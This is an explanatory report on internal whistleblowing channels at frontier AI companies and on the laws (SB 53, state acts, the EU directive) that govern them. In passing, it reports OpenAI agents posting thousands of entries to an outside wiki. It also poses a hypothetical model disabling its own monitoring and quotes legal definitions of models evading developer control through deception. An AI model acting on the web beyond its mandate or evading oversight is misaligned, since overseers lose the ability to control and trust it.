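# Internal anonymous reporting hotlines at AI companies: how they work and whether they are adequate for safety concerns

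## What an internal reporting channel is and how AI companies came to have one

An internal reporting channel is any route a company provides for its staff to report wrongdoing or danger internally, outside ordinary discussion with a manager. The most familiar kind is the hotline, a telephone number or web form that accepts anonymous reports. An outside vendor usually supplies the platform. Large companies have long used hotlines for complaints about fraud, theft and harassment. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, now also use them for complaints that an AI model, or the company's handling of it, is dangerous.

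Both are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Comparisons of reporting policies usually also include Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral.

Staff at AI companies can learn of a problem well before outsiders do. In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, wrote to outside websites. Independent researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German software wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). An employee worried about the episode at the time would have had to decide where to raise the concern.

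### Managers, hotlines and outside authorities

Employees ordinarily raise concerns with a manager or a colleague. The current version of OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026) steers safety concerns towards normal working discussion where possible, on the grounds that judging them takes a lot of context. That is fair for technical disputes, but the manager who hears the concern may have made the decision at issue or may report to the person who did.

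A hotline lets staff report a concern without going through their manager. OpenAI's hotline is called the Integrity Line. The Compliance team tracks each safety report made there, consults people who know the subject, and tells the reporter when the review is over. Staff can also approach Compliance under their own names, which is an internal reporting channel too, though not a hotline.

People use "whistleblowing" for reports made either inside or outside a company, which causes some confusion. When someone reports internally, the company picks the investigator, decides what counts as an answer and closes the case. When someone reports to a regulator, the police or a member of Congress, that authority makes those decisions, and some authorities can compel the company to hand over documents. OpenAI's policy allows staff to report to an authority without telling the company first. The law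 protects reports to the press much less often.

Anonymous reporting also differs from confidential reporting. The recipient of an anonymous report does not know who made it, while the recipient of a confidential report knows but promises to limit who else finds out. That promise usually has exceptions. For staff in the European Union, OpenAI promises not to share a reporter's identity beyond authorised personnel without consent, except where the law requires it. OpenAI says it cannot access the metadata that would identify an anonymous user of the Integrity Line. The line also allows two-way messaging, so investigators can ask anonymous reporters questions.

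### A form built for fraud

The modern corporate hotline owes much to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The act requires a listed company's audit committee, the group of directors who oversee its accounts, to set up procedures for complaints about accounting and auditing that let employees submit concerns confidentially and anonymously. Many companies then opened the same line to reports of bribery, harassment and other violations of their codes of conduct.

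The design suits fraud well. Fraud has normally already happened, a rule forbids it, and the proof tends to be in records an investigator can obtain. The audit committee is also somewhat independent of the managers who may have falsified the accounts.

OpenAI was not a listed company in 2024, so the Act's rule for audit committees did not bind it, but its reporting channel still reflected that rule. When OpenAI (2024) first published its Raising Concerns Policy, financial improprieties came first in the list of example concerns, and the company's process sent certain categories of report to the board's Audit Committee. AI safety came fourth, and the entry covered only violations of law, regulation or company policy.

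### The dispute of 2024

OpenAI introduced its hotline, the Integrity Line, in the spring of 2024. The company dated the launch to April in the blog post accompanying its revised policy (OpenAI, 2026), but its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a group of senators in July 2024 that it was March. Both dates are before the events that brought the hotline to public attention.

Those began in May 2024, when the news site Vox reported on the agreements that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. The agreements barred them from ever criticising the company, and people who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign. OpenAI backed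 down after the coverage.

The following month, Kokotajlo and twelve others signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven of the thirteen worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. The letter argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have only weak duties to share it. It also argued that employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements let them complain only to the company that might be at fault.

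Whistleblower law did not fill the gap, in the signers' view, because it concentrated on illegal activity, while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. This is the letter's central objection, and it is easy to see its force. A researcher who believes that a model is too dangerous to release may have no broken law to point to. The signers asked companies to commit to four principles:

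1. to make and enforce no agreement that bars criticism of the company over risk, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested benefits;
2. to provide a verifiably anonymous process through which current and former staff can raise concerns about risk with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise;
3. to support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise these concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, so long as they protect trade secrets;
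4. not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signers qualified the last of these, accepting that once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should use it before going public.

The objection was somewhat too broad as a statement about American law, but it was close to right for most of the people who signed it. In comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, LawAI (2025), a research institute on law and AI, pointed to several American statutes that already protect people who report danger rather than illegality. Its examples come from federal civil-service law, railway safety law and an Illinois act. The first two don't protect a researcher at a private AI company, and whether the third does depends on the state. Wording about danger to public health may also be too narrow.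 In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gave AI persuasion as an example of a risk that such wording might not clearly cover. California has since narrowed the gap with SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026.

OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee led by board members and company safety leaders, Axios reported in *OpenAI insiders' call*. The reply was accurate, but the signers had asked for more than a way to leave an anonymous message. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee and one of the signers, later described a good system in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* as one that sends an anonymous report simultaneously to every director, a relevant regulator and a government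 body with technical expertise. His example of a bad system was a phone line to a single director who can tell who is calling and can bury an embarrassing report. The Integrity Line falls somewhere between the two, because it takes anonymous reports but the people who receive them work for OpenAI.

Five senators wrote to OpenAI on 22 July 2024, asking it to describe its whistleblower channels and say to whom those channels report (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). Kwon's reply mentioned the Integrity Line. On 8 August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked how many reports the hotline had received, how many had reached the board, what had come of them, and whether OpenAI had penalised any of the employees involved (Office of Senator Warren, 2024). Outsiders would have learned more about the hotline from answers to these questions than from any description of its procedures.

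### From private rules to published ones

In October 2024 OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its internal whistleblowing policy, a three-page document. Outsiders could then criticise it, and Transformer, a news outlet on AI policy, noted that OpenAI's reporting channels ran through the legal team, whose job is also to defend the company.

No other company followed for more than a year. In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people who raise concerns from inside AI companies, launched a campaign called Publish Your Policies. Whistleblower-Netzwerk (2025), the German charity that hosts AIWI, listed Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral as companies that had published no such policy. More than 35 signatories joined the campaign, including former AI company employees and legal scholars.

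The campaign's case, as AIWI's *AI Companies: Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies* sets it out, is that nobody can assess a system without seeing its rules, and that staff who do not know the rules will not trust them. AIWI grades companies on a scale of three levels:

- Level 0: the company discloses that a policy exists, perhaps with a contact address.
- Level 1: the company publishes the policy itself, including who may report, what they may report and how an investigation runs.
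- Level 2: the company publishes evidence of results, such as the number of reports, their outcomes and complaints of retaliation.

When AIWI drew up the scale, only OpenAI was at Level 1 and no company had reached Level 2, so no AI company had yet published the kind of figures Warren and Trahan had requested. AIWI says the scale measures openness, not quality, so a company could publish a poor policy and still score well.

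At least one AI company, which AIWI has declined to name, responded to the campaign by sending AIWI a cease-and-desist letter. The industry's broader concern is trade secrets. The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections because they could expose such secrets. That argument has some merit against a broad right to disclose but very little against publishing a policy, which describes a procedure and need not mention how any model works.

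Anthropic published part of its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. The published document covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for testing its models and limiting their dangers. Anthropic has kept its policies on other misconduct private. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) praised the company as the first to publish without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. That praise may be a little generous, because SB 53, which requires the largest developers to offer an anonymous channel, was two weeks from taking effect. However, the law does not require them to publish their policies.

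On 12 January 2026, OpenAI replaced its three-page Raising Concerns Policy with a thirteen-page version. The new policy separated AI safety concerns from misconduct and put the Compliance team in charge of the process. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judged it the most comprehensive policy from any frontier developer. In a preliminary reading, AIWI found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's thirteen recommendations. OpenAI told AIWI that the revision was already under way before the recommendations arrived, so it is hard to tell how much the campaign influenced it.

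According to the latest information on each company, two of the six have published a policy, one of them only in part. The entries for the other four date from December 2025 (Mistral) and January 2026 (Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), and any of these may be out of date. The Future of Life Institute's review *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) and its accompanying notes on individual companies describe what Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI disclose short of a full policy. The review does not cover Mistral. The entry for that company is based on AIWI's campaign page, which records only that a policy exists.

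| Company | Published policy | What else is public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes: October 2024, revised January 2026 | The Integrity Line's web address |
| Anthropic | In part: December 2025, Responsible Scaling Policy breaches only | A short description of its channels for safety concerns |
| Google DeepMind | No | Google's code of conduct, which describes reporting channels and bars retaliation |
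| Meta | No | A code of conduct, a link to a hotline, and a reference to a whistleblower policy that the public cannot retrieve |
| xAI | No | A statement that staff have protections for reporting imminent threats to public safety to government agencies |
| Mistral | No | The existence of a policy |

Publishing reporting policies has not settled the disputes that began in 2024. Wilkins (2026), drawing on *Washington Post* reporting, writes in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that in November 2026 staff at Google DeepMind in London were contesting a non-disparagement clause that many had signed as a condition of employment. A month earlier OpenAI, the company with the fullest published policy, had fired three safety researchers. OpenAI said that they had mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute. In the commentary *The White House wants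 AI companies to police themselves*, AIWI's founder, writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, treats the firings as proof that companies cannot police themselves (Koch, 2026). One disputed case is weak evidence for such a general claim, but it is a reminder that a written policy is a poor guide to how a company will behave under strain.

The signers of the 2024 letter were willing to have staff try an internal process first, provided it was adequate. A fraud hotline is adequate if it brings the report to an honest person who can examine the records. Catastrophic risk, the danger of mass death or very large damage from an AI model, is a harder case. The harm has not happened yet, there may be no rule against the conduct, few people can judge the evidence, and the disputed decision may be the chief executive's own. An adequate channel for such concerns may therefore need to do more than a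 fraud hotline does.

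## What the law requires of an internal channel

At least three American states have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to give some of their staff an anonymous internal reporting channel. California's law is already in force, and the duties in Connecticut and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Both states borrowed heavily from California's wording, so the gaps in that wording matter there too.

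### Which companies must provide a channel

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires large frontier developers to provide an internal reporting channel, under section 1107.1 of the state's Labor Code. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later rounds of training on the same model. A large frontier developer also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including the revenue of companies under common control. The ban on silencing or punishing covered staff who report applies to all frontier developers.

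In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* named OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and OpenAI as the only large one. Google and Meta were not named because there was no public evidence that they had passed the computing threshold, though both earn far more than $500 million. The list is almost a year old and is probably too short now.

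### What staff may report

Staff may use the channel if they believe the company's activities present a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. They may also use it to report violations of SB 53's transparency rules.

Catastrophic risk has a narrow meaning here. It is a foreseeable and material risk that the company's development, storage, use or deployment of a general-purpose model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

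- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The legislature excluded risks that come from information already public in a similar form, from lawful federal government activity, and from harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

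These limits exclude much of what a safety researcher might want to report. The Institute for Law & AI points out that if a human directs a model to carry out a cyberattack, the risk falls outside the definition, however large the attack. Hundreds of deaths at different times and in different ways may not count as a single incident. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) objects to the exclusion of federal activity, citing the atomic tests in Nevada, which were lawful but killed people and damaged their health. Luskin also calls the numerical thresholds arbitrary and hard to prove, and expects companies to exploit them in court.

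The objection to the thresholds is strong, because a researcher who finds that a model gives useful help with designing pathogens cannot know whether the likely death toll is 40 or 40,000. However, the thresholds weaken protection from retaliation more than they restrict use of the channel, which requires only an honest belief.

The right to report violations is useful because SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, to report critical safety incidents to the state, and to avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A researcher who sees the company skip a test it committed to in its framework can now report a violation of law, an option the signers of the 2024 open letter generally lacked. But the company writes the framework, so it has a large say in what counts as a violation.

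### Who may use it

The channel is for covered employees. SB 53 defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Those incidents are:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) that causes death, injury or property loss;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
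- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

It is unclear how many people this definition covers. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that, on a broad reading, anyone who works on information security is addressing the risk of stolen weights, so a substantial share of the staff could qualify. On a narrow reading, only the safety team, or only its members who work on catastrophic risk, would qualify. The institute thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but that the courts may have to decide. In the meantime, employees may have to choose whether to report without knowing if they are covered.

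Even the broad reading leaves out people who are well placed to notice a problem. Suppose an engineer who maintains the computers used for training sees in the logs that a model has switched off part of its own monitoring. The engineer's job is to keep the machines running, so SB 53 does not clearly give them the right to use the anonymous channel. The same is true of a product manager who learns that a launch went ahead despite a failed safety test, and of a press officer who knows that a public statement about risk is false.

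All three have some protection under section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, which covers any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to someone with authority to investigate it. The institute infers that all employees can most likely use the new channel to report violations. That may be optimistic, because protection from retaliation does not oblige the company to open its anonymous line to everyone, and the institute accepts that access is uncertain. If the danger breaks no law, the engineer has no right to use the channel and no protection under either section.

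Contractors are worse off because neither section covers them, though AI companies often rely on them for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). According to Luskin, consultants and external auditors are also left out. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists this change among the amendments that answered opponents' concerns. The versions of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that an earlier draft offered the channel to any employee. The amendment that narrowed it to covered employees also widened what they could report, from false statements about risk to any violation of the transparency rules.

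The best argument for the limit, which the institute acknowledges, is that people responsible for these risks will make better-informed reports. But a company can have experts review reports and close the poor ones without turning everyone else away. Limiting eligibility to a small pool of staff also makes an anonymous reporter easier to identify.

### Good faith and reasonable cause

SB 53 sets a lower bar for using the channel than for protection from retaliation. Under the codified text, which FindLaw (2026) reproduces, a covered employee may use the channel if they believe in good faith that the information shows a danger or a violation, but the ban on retaliation applies only if they have reasonable cause for that belief. Reasonable cause depends on the evidence as well as the employee's honesty.

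The Institute for Law & AI notes that an employee can therefore use the channel as the legislature intended and still have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company identifies and punishes them. Early evidence of a dangerous capability is often ambiguous, so this gap could affect the reports a company most needs.

The ban on retaliation also depends on who receives the report. Inside the company, the recipient must be someone with authority over the reporter, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. A compliance officer who reads hotline reports is not usually the reporter's boss and may not be a covered employee. The act does not list the official channel as a recipient, but a court would probably include it, since the act requires courts to interpret it liberally.

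### What the company must do with a report

The company must update the reporter every month on the status of its investigation and any action it has taken, so it needs a way to message people who report anonymously.

The company must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. The Institute for Law & AI considers this the most important feature of the channel, because it gives the board an accurate picture of employees' concerns and a check on the people who run the process. It partly addresses Saunders's fear that a single recipient would bury an embarrassing report. But a company can easily release a model between quarterly updates.

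If a report alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, an exception frees the company from the duty to share it with that person. The exception does not apply if a researcher writes that a model is too dangerous to release but does not accuse the chief executive who approved it. Even when the exception applies, California does not forbid the company to show the report to the person accused, whereas Connecticut does.

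A frontier developer must also tell staff about their rights. It can display a permanent notice at work, give new covered employees an equivalent notice, and periodically send one to those who work remotely. Or it can write to every covered employee at least once a year and make sure each of them acknowledges the notice. For the second method, the company has to either decide who its covered employees are or write to everyone, which would be more helpful.

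### What "reasonable" leaves open

SB 53 requires a "reasonable internal process" but does not define the phrase. It does not require the people who receive or investigate a report to be independent of management, or to have the power to obtain documents, order a test or delay a release. It also sets no deadline for a decision, so a company could send monthly updates for a year saying that its review continues.

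The Institute for Law & AI is most concerned about who runs the channel. In-house lawyers owe their duty to the company, and an executive could be the subject of a report, so putting either in charge could deter staff from reporting. The statute does not expressly rule out either arrangement. It also does not require a confidentiality policy or explicitly stop the company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. OpenAI's 2024 arrangement, which routed reports through its legal team, might well have met the statute's requirements.

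A judge could find some channels too weak to be reasonable, such as one where only the accused person reads the reports, but someone would have to bring a case first.

### Who can enforce the duty

SB 53's largest penalty, up to $1 million per violation, does not cover violations of the internal channel requirement. California's Attorney General can seek it when a large frontier developer fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. The penalty may still apply indirectly, since a company that describes its reporting channel in its framework and then fails to run it as described has arguably broken the framework. That gives a cautious company a reason to leave the channel out of its framework.

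The ordinary Labor Code penalty is much smaller. The Institute for Law & AI puts it at up to $10,000 per violation, or 0.002% of the revenue threshold for a large company.

Employees can also go to court. A judge can award attorney's fees to an employee who wins, and can order temporary relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred. The order stays in force during an appeal. In a retaliation case, the employee has to show that the report contributed to how the company treated them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. Luskin objects that the section does not mention back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, and predicts litigation over what an employee can recover. The institute, however, expects damages to be available.

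These remedies mostly suit someone the company has already punished. An employee suing over a slow or badly run channel would normally have to use their own name, and so give up the anonymity the channel is meant to provide.

The law also does not require companies to publish anything about the reports they receive internally, so outsiders will learn little from it about how well internal channels work. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish yearly aggregate information about the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed.

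The two assessments of SB 53 differ more in tone than in substance. The institute calls the whistleblower provisions a partial success, mainly because they let staff report many more safety issues. Luskin thinks the restrictions make the law almost unusable. That is too harsh a judgment of the internal channel, since an honest belief is enough to use it and the company must reply. But Luskin is right that it leaves out many people.

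### The European rules

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 is more specific about who handles a report. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel and appoint an impartial person or department to follow up reports. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and, within three months of the acknowledgement, tell the reporter what they have done or plan to do, and why. They must also keep the reporter's identity from everyone except authorised staff, unless the reporter consents or the law requires disclosure. OpenAI's promise to its EU staff closely follows this rule.

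Since 2 August 2026 the directive has applied to infringements of the EU's AI Act. That act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so the directive can cover a report of inadequate safety testing. The directive does not cover a danger that breaks no EU rule, whereas California law covers some dangers of this kind.

The directive protects a much wider group than SB 53 does, including contractors, former staff, job applicants, and relatives who might suffer at work because of a report. The Institute for Law & AI thinks protecting relatives matters in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both spouses often work in AI. California is stricter on some points. It requires monthly updates and regular reports to directors, and it guarantees anonymity, while the directive lets each member state decide whether companies must accept anonymous reports.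 The directive takes effect through national law, so it does more for staff at Mistral in Paris than for a researcher in San Francisco. Neither law gives the recipient of a report the power to stop a release.

### Other states, Congress and the White House

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeats California's requirement for an internal reporting channel almost word for word. But it provides no obvious way to enforce that requirement. Its penalties do not cover the channel, it creates no private right to sue, and the independent audits it requires from 2028 test compliance with the rules on safety frameworks, not the whistleblower section. Illinois does protect employees who report concerns better than California does. The general Illinois Whistleblower Act covers all employees who report a substantial and specific danger in good faith, and SB 315 extends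 that act to violations of the new AI law.

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) sets a penalty of only $1,000 for each violation of the channel duty. The state's Attorney General can also ask a court to order compliance, which is likely to matter more to a company of this size. Updates to the reporter need only be "reasonable" rather than monthly. Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026) points out that the state's definition of catastrophic risk omits a model that evades its developer's control. Loss of control is therefore not in itself one of the dangers that covered employees are entitled to report, even though those employees include the staff who manage that risk.

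The final text of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, neither requires an internal channel nor protects whistleblowers. Earlier drafts did include whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's, so the main effect of the omission is that staff have no guaranteed internal channel.

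| Measure | Is an internal channel required? | Contact with the reporter | Penalty for having no channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | Monthly updates | Outside the $1 million penalty; Labor Code remedies only |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | Yes, by 1 January 2027 | "Reasonable" updates | Up to $1,000 per violation, and court orders |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes, from 1 January 2027 | Monthly updates | None specified |
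| New York, RAISE Act | No | None required | None |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes, for companies with 50 or more workers | Acknowledgement in seven days, feedback in three months | Depends on national law |

Congress could still override state laws such as SB 53, which does not apply where federal law preempts it. The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from June 2026, included whistleblower protections but could also have displaced several state laws on AI developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft was broader than those laws in some respects. For example, its definition of catastrophic risk did not require a single incident, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

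In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, one bill that grew out of that draft (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), Transformer compares a revised version with two other proposals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. None of the three is law, and none would override stronger state laws, so California's duty would remain in force if they passed. A separate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect people who report. For now, no federal AI statute requires a developer to provide an internal channel for safety concerns.

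The White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments by six AI companies, may fill part of that gap. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. A reporting channel would fit among such controls, but the accord adds no settled requirement for one until the standards appear.

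## Which concerns a channel accepts

A company can open its channel to more people and more kinds of concern than SB 53 requires. OpenAI accepts almost any worry about harm from its models. The only reporting policy Anthropic has published covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The difference matters most to a researcher who thinks a model is dangerous but cannot point to a broken rule, the situation that troubled the signers of the 2024 open letter.

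### OpenAI's two tracks

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) divides concerns into misconduct and AI safety concerns. Misconduct is conduct that violates the law, regulations or company policy, or that creates a health and safety risk in the workplace. An AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology might harm its customers, other people or society at large. Nobody needs to have broken a rule, and the harm can fall far short of a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. OpenAI gives seven examples:

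- failure to comply with the Preparedness Framework, its own rules for testing models and limiting their dangers;
- harmful answers from a model, including biased and misleading ones;
- product features that people could use to commit fraud, spread falsehoods or invade privacy;
- holes in the work of aligning, red-teaming or launching a model;
- weak safeguards against dangers the company already knows about;
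- new abilities in a model that bring new dangers;
- poor handling of data, poor monitoring or a careless rollout.

The two tracks overlap. A breach of the Preparedness Framework is on this list, but OpenAI also lists intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. The track may therefore depend on intent, which the reporter often cannot know. A researcher who finds that a test never ran may be unable to tell whether a manager cancelled it or somebody forgot. The track matters because OpenAI investigates misconduct but gives safety concerns a review that it does not consider a formal investigation.

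OpenAI's standard is also slightly stricter than the word "any" suggests. It defines good faith as a reasonable belief that the concern needs further attention, while the channel that SB 53 requires is open to anyone with an honest belief. OpenAI asks staff to raise safety concerns that discussion has not addressed, but lets them go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time.

The misconduct list includes leaks to the media and other unauthorised disclosures. The same line therefore takes reports about dangerous models and about colleagues who leak, which may make some staff wary of using it.

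### Anthropic's single standard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises staff a process for reporting "potential noncompliance with this policy" anonymously or by name. AIWI notes that violations of the law and other misconduct fall under the company's unpublished policies.

In July 2026, Anthropic described three channels through which staff can raise safety concerns: an emergency system for incidents involving harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and a channel specifically for violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). It promises confidentiality protections for all three but describes only the last as anonymous.

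The one channel with published rules covers breaches of the RSP, Anthropic's voluntary policy, which does not contain all of the company's safety rules. The RSP's danger thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic deals with cyberattacks and harmful manipulation in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with SB 53. If Anthropic skipped a cyberattack test that the framework requires, it could violate state law, but this would not obviously be a breach of the RSP. A researcher who learned of it may therefore have to report it elsewhere.

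### What the companies told a survey

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked companies which of five kinds of concern their whistleblowing policies explicitly covered.

| Kind of concern | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of law | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Breaches of the company's public safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Credible safety concerns that may break no policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
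| Pressure to lower safety standards or suppress concerns | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Misleading outsiders about AI capabilities | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Anthropic's answer is much broader than its published policy. Both can be accurate if the unpublished policies cover the rest, but outsiders cannot check. Google DeepMind referred the institute to Google's public code of conduct and to several internal policies that cover whistleblowing, so outsiders also cannot tell how much of the claimed scope depends on the internal policies.

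xAI's answers are harder to explain. In the Future of Life Institute's previous survey, in July 2025, xAI had claimed to cover everything on the list except breaches of its safety framework. It may have narrowed its policy, or whoever filled in the form may have read "explicitly" more strictly the second time.

### Who may use each channel

OpenAI's policy applies to employees, interns, agents, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company, so the engineer, product manager and press officer whom SB 53 may leave out could all use the Integrity Line. In a footnote to the misconduct rules, OpenAI tells contractors to go to their own employer first if the matter does not involve OpenAI employees and is not an emergency. That exception should rarely affect a report about how OpenAI handles a model, since OpenAI employees would normally be involved.

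OpenAI's general definition of personnel does not mention former staff, though its appendix for the European Union extends protection to former employees, job applicants, suppliers and others where EU law requires it. In the late-2025 survey, OpenAI said only that former employees had fewer channels available, since they cannot, for example, speak to a current human resources representative.

In the RSP, Anthropic promises its "staff" a reporting process. AIWI found that the company's December 2025 reporting policy was written for employees and board members but also seemed open to research partners and organisations that evaluate models. In the survey, Anthropic said it protected former employees, contractors, academic collaborators, suppliers and people who assist a whistleblower. Google DeepMind named the same groups, with fewer channels for former employees and contractors. In July 2025,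 xAI said its policy applied only to its employees.

Much of this access goes beyond what SB 53 requires, so a company could withdraw it without breaking that law.

### When the company changes its rules

If a channel accepts only reports of breaches of the company's own rules, the company can narrow what staff can report by loosening those rules, even if the reporting policy stays the same.

In 2024, for example, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP and found that it had completed its latest round of model evaluations three days after the required three-month interval. It responded partly by extending the interval to six months, to avoid rushed and lower-quality testing. The delay was trivial and the reason for the change was fair, but an evaluation completed five months after the previous one would now comply with the policy, when before it would have been a breach.

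In May 2025 Anthropic changed its ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections against theft of its models, so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that they did not significantly affect the risk. After the change, a security engineer who thought a skilled colleague could steal a model could no longer report that weakness as a breach of the standard.

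The February 2026 revision went much further. Anthropic committed in the original RSP to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company no longer commits to following those recommendations on its own. It reasons that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

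Under the current version, 3.4, Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment as needed in two situations:

- It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
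- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained. It must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

In the past, an employee who believed that Anthropic was training a model without adequate safeguards could report a breach of the RSP. Now the employee would usually have to show that one of these situations applied, which requires knowing about competitors' unreleased models. The goals in Anthropic's safety roadmap do not help much either, because the company describes them as public goals and not hard commitments.

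The revision added requirements for Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, and show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees. Staff therefore have more grounds than before to report procedural failures, but fewer grounds to report the company for failing to stop.

Anthropic also updated its reporting policy at the same time, releasing the new version to staff in February 2026 and posting it publicly on 24 March. Anthropic says the update expanded the reporting channels, let employees make informal inquiries about possible RSP violations, and aligned the policy with version 3.0. Informal inquiries should help employees who are unsure whether a rule applies. But none of these changes extended the policy to dangers outside the RSP, so they did not replace what staff had lost.

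The scope can also widen when events trigger new duties. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic told American securities regulators it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Once a model crosses that threshold, Anthropic must obtain an external review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers the model, and failing to do so would be a breach. However, Anthropic based its decision on what it expects from future models, and its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, concluded that this model had not met the threshold. An employee would therefore struggle to tell whether the duty has begun. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for interpreting the policy, is also one of the people who receive reports.

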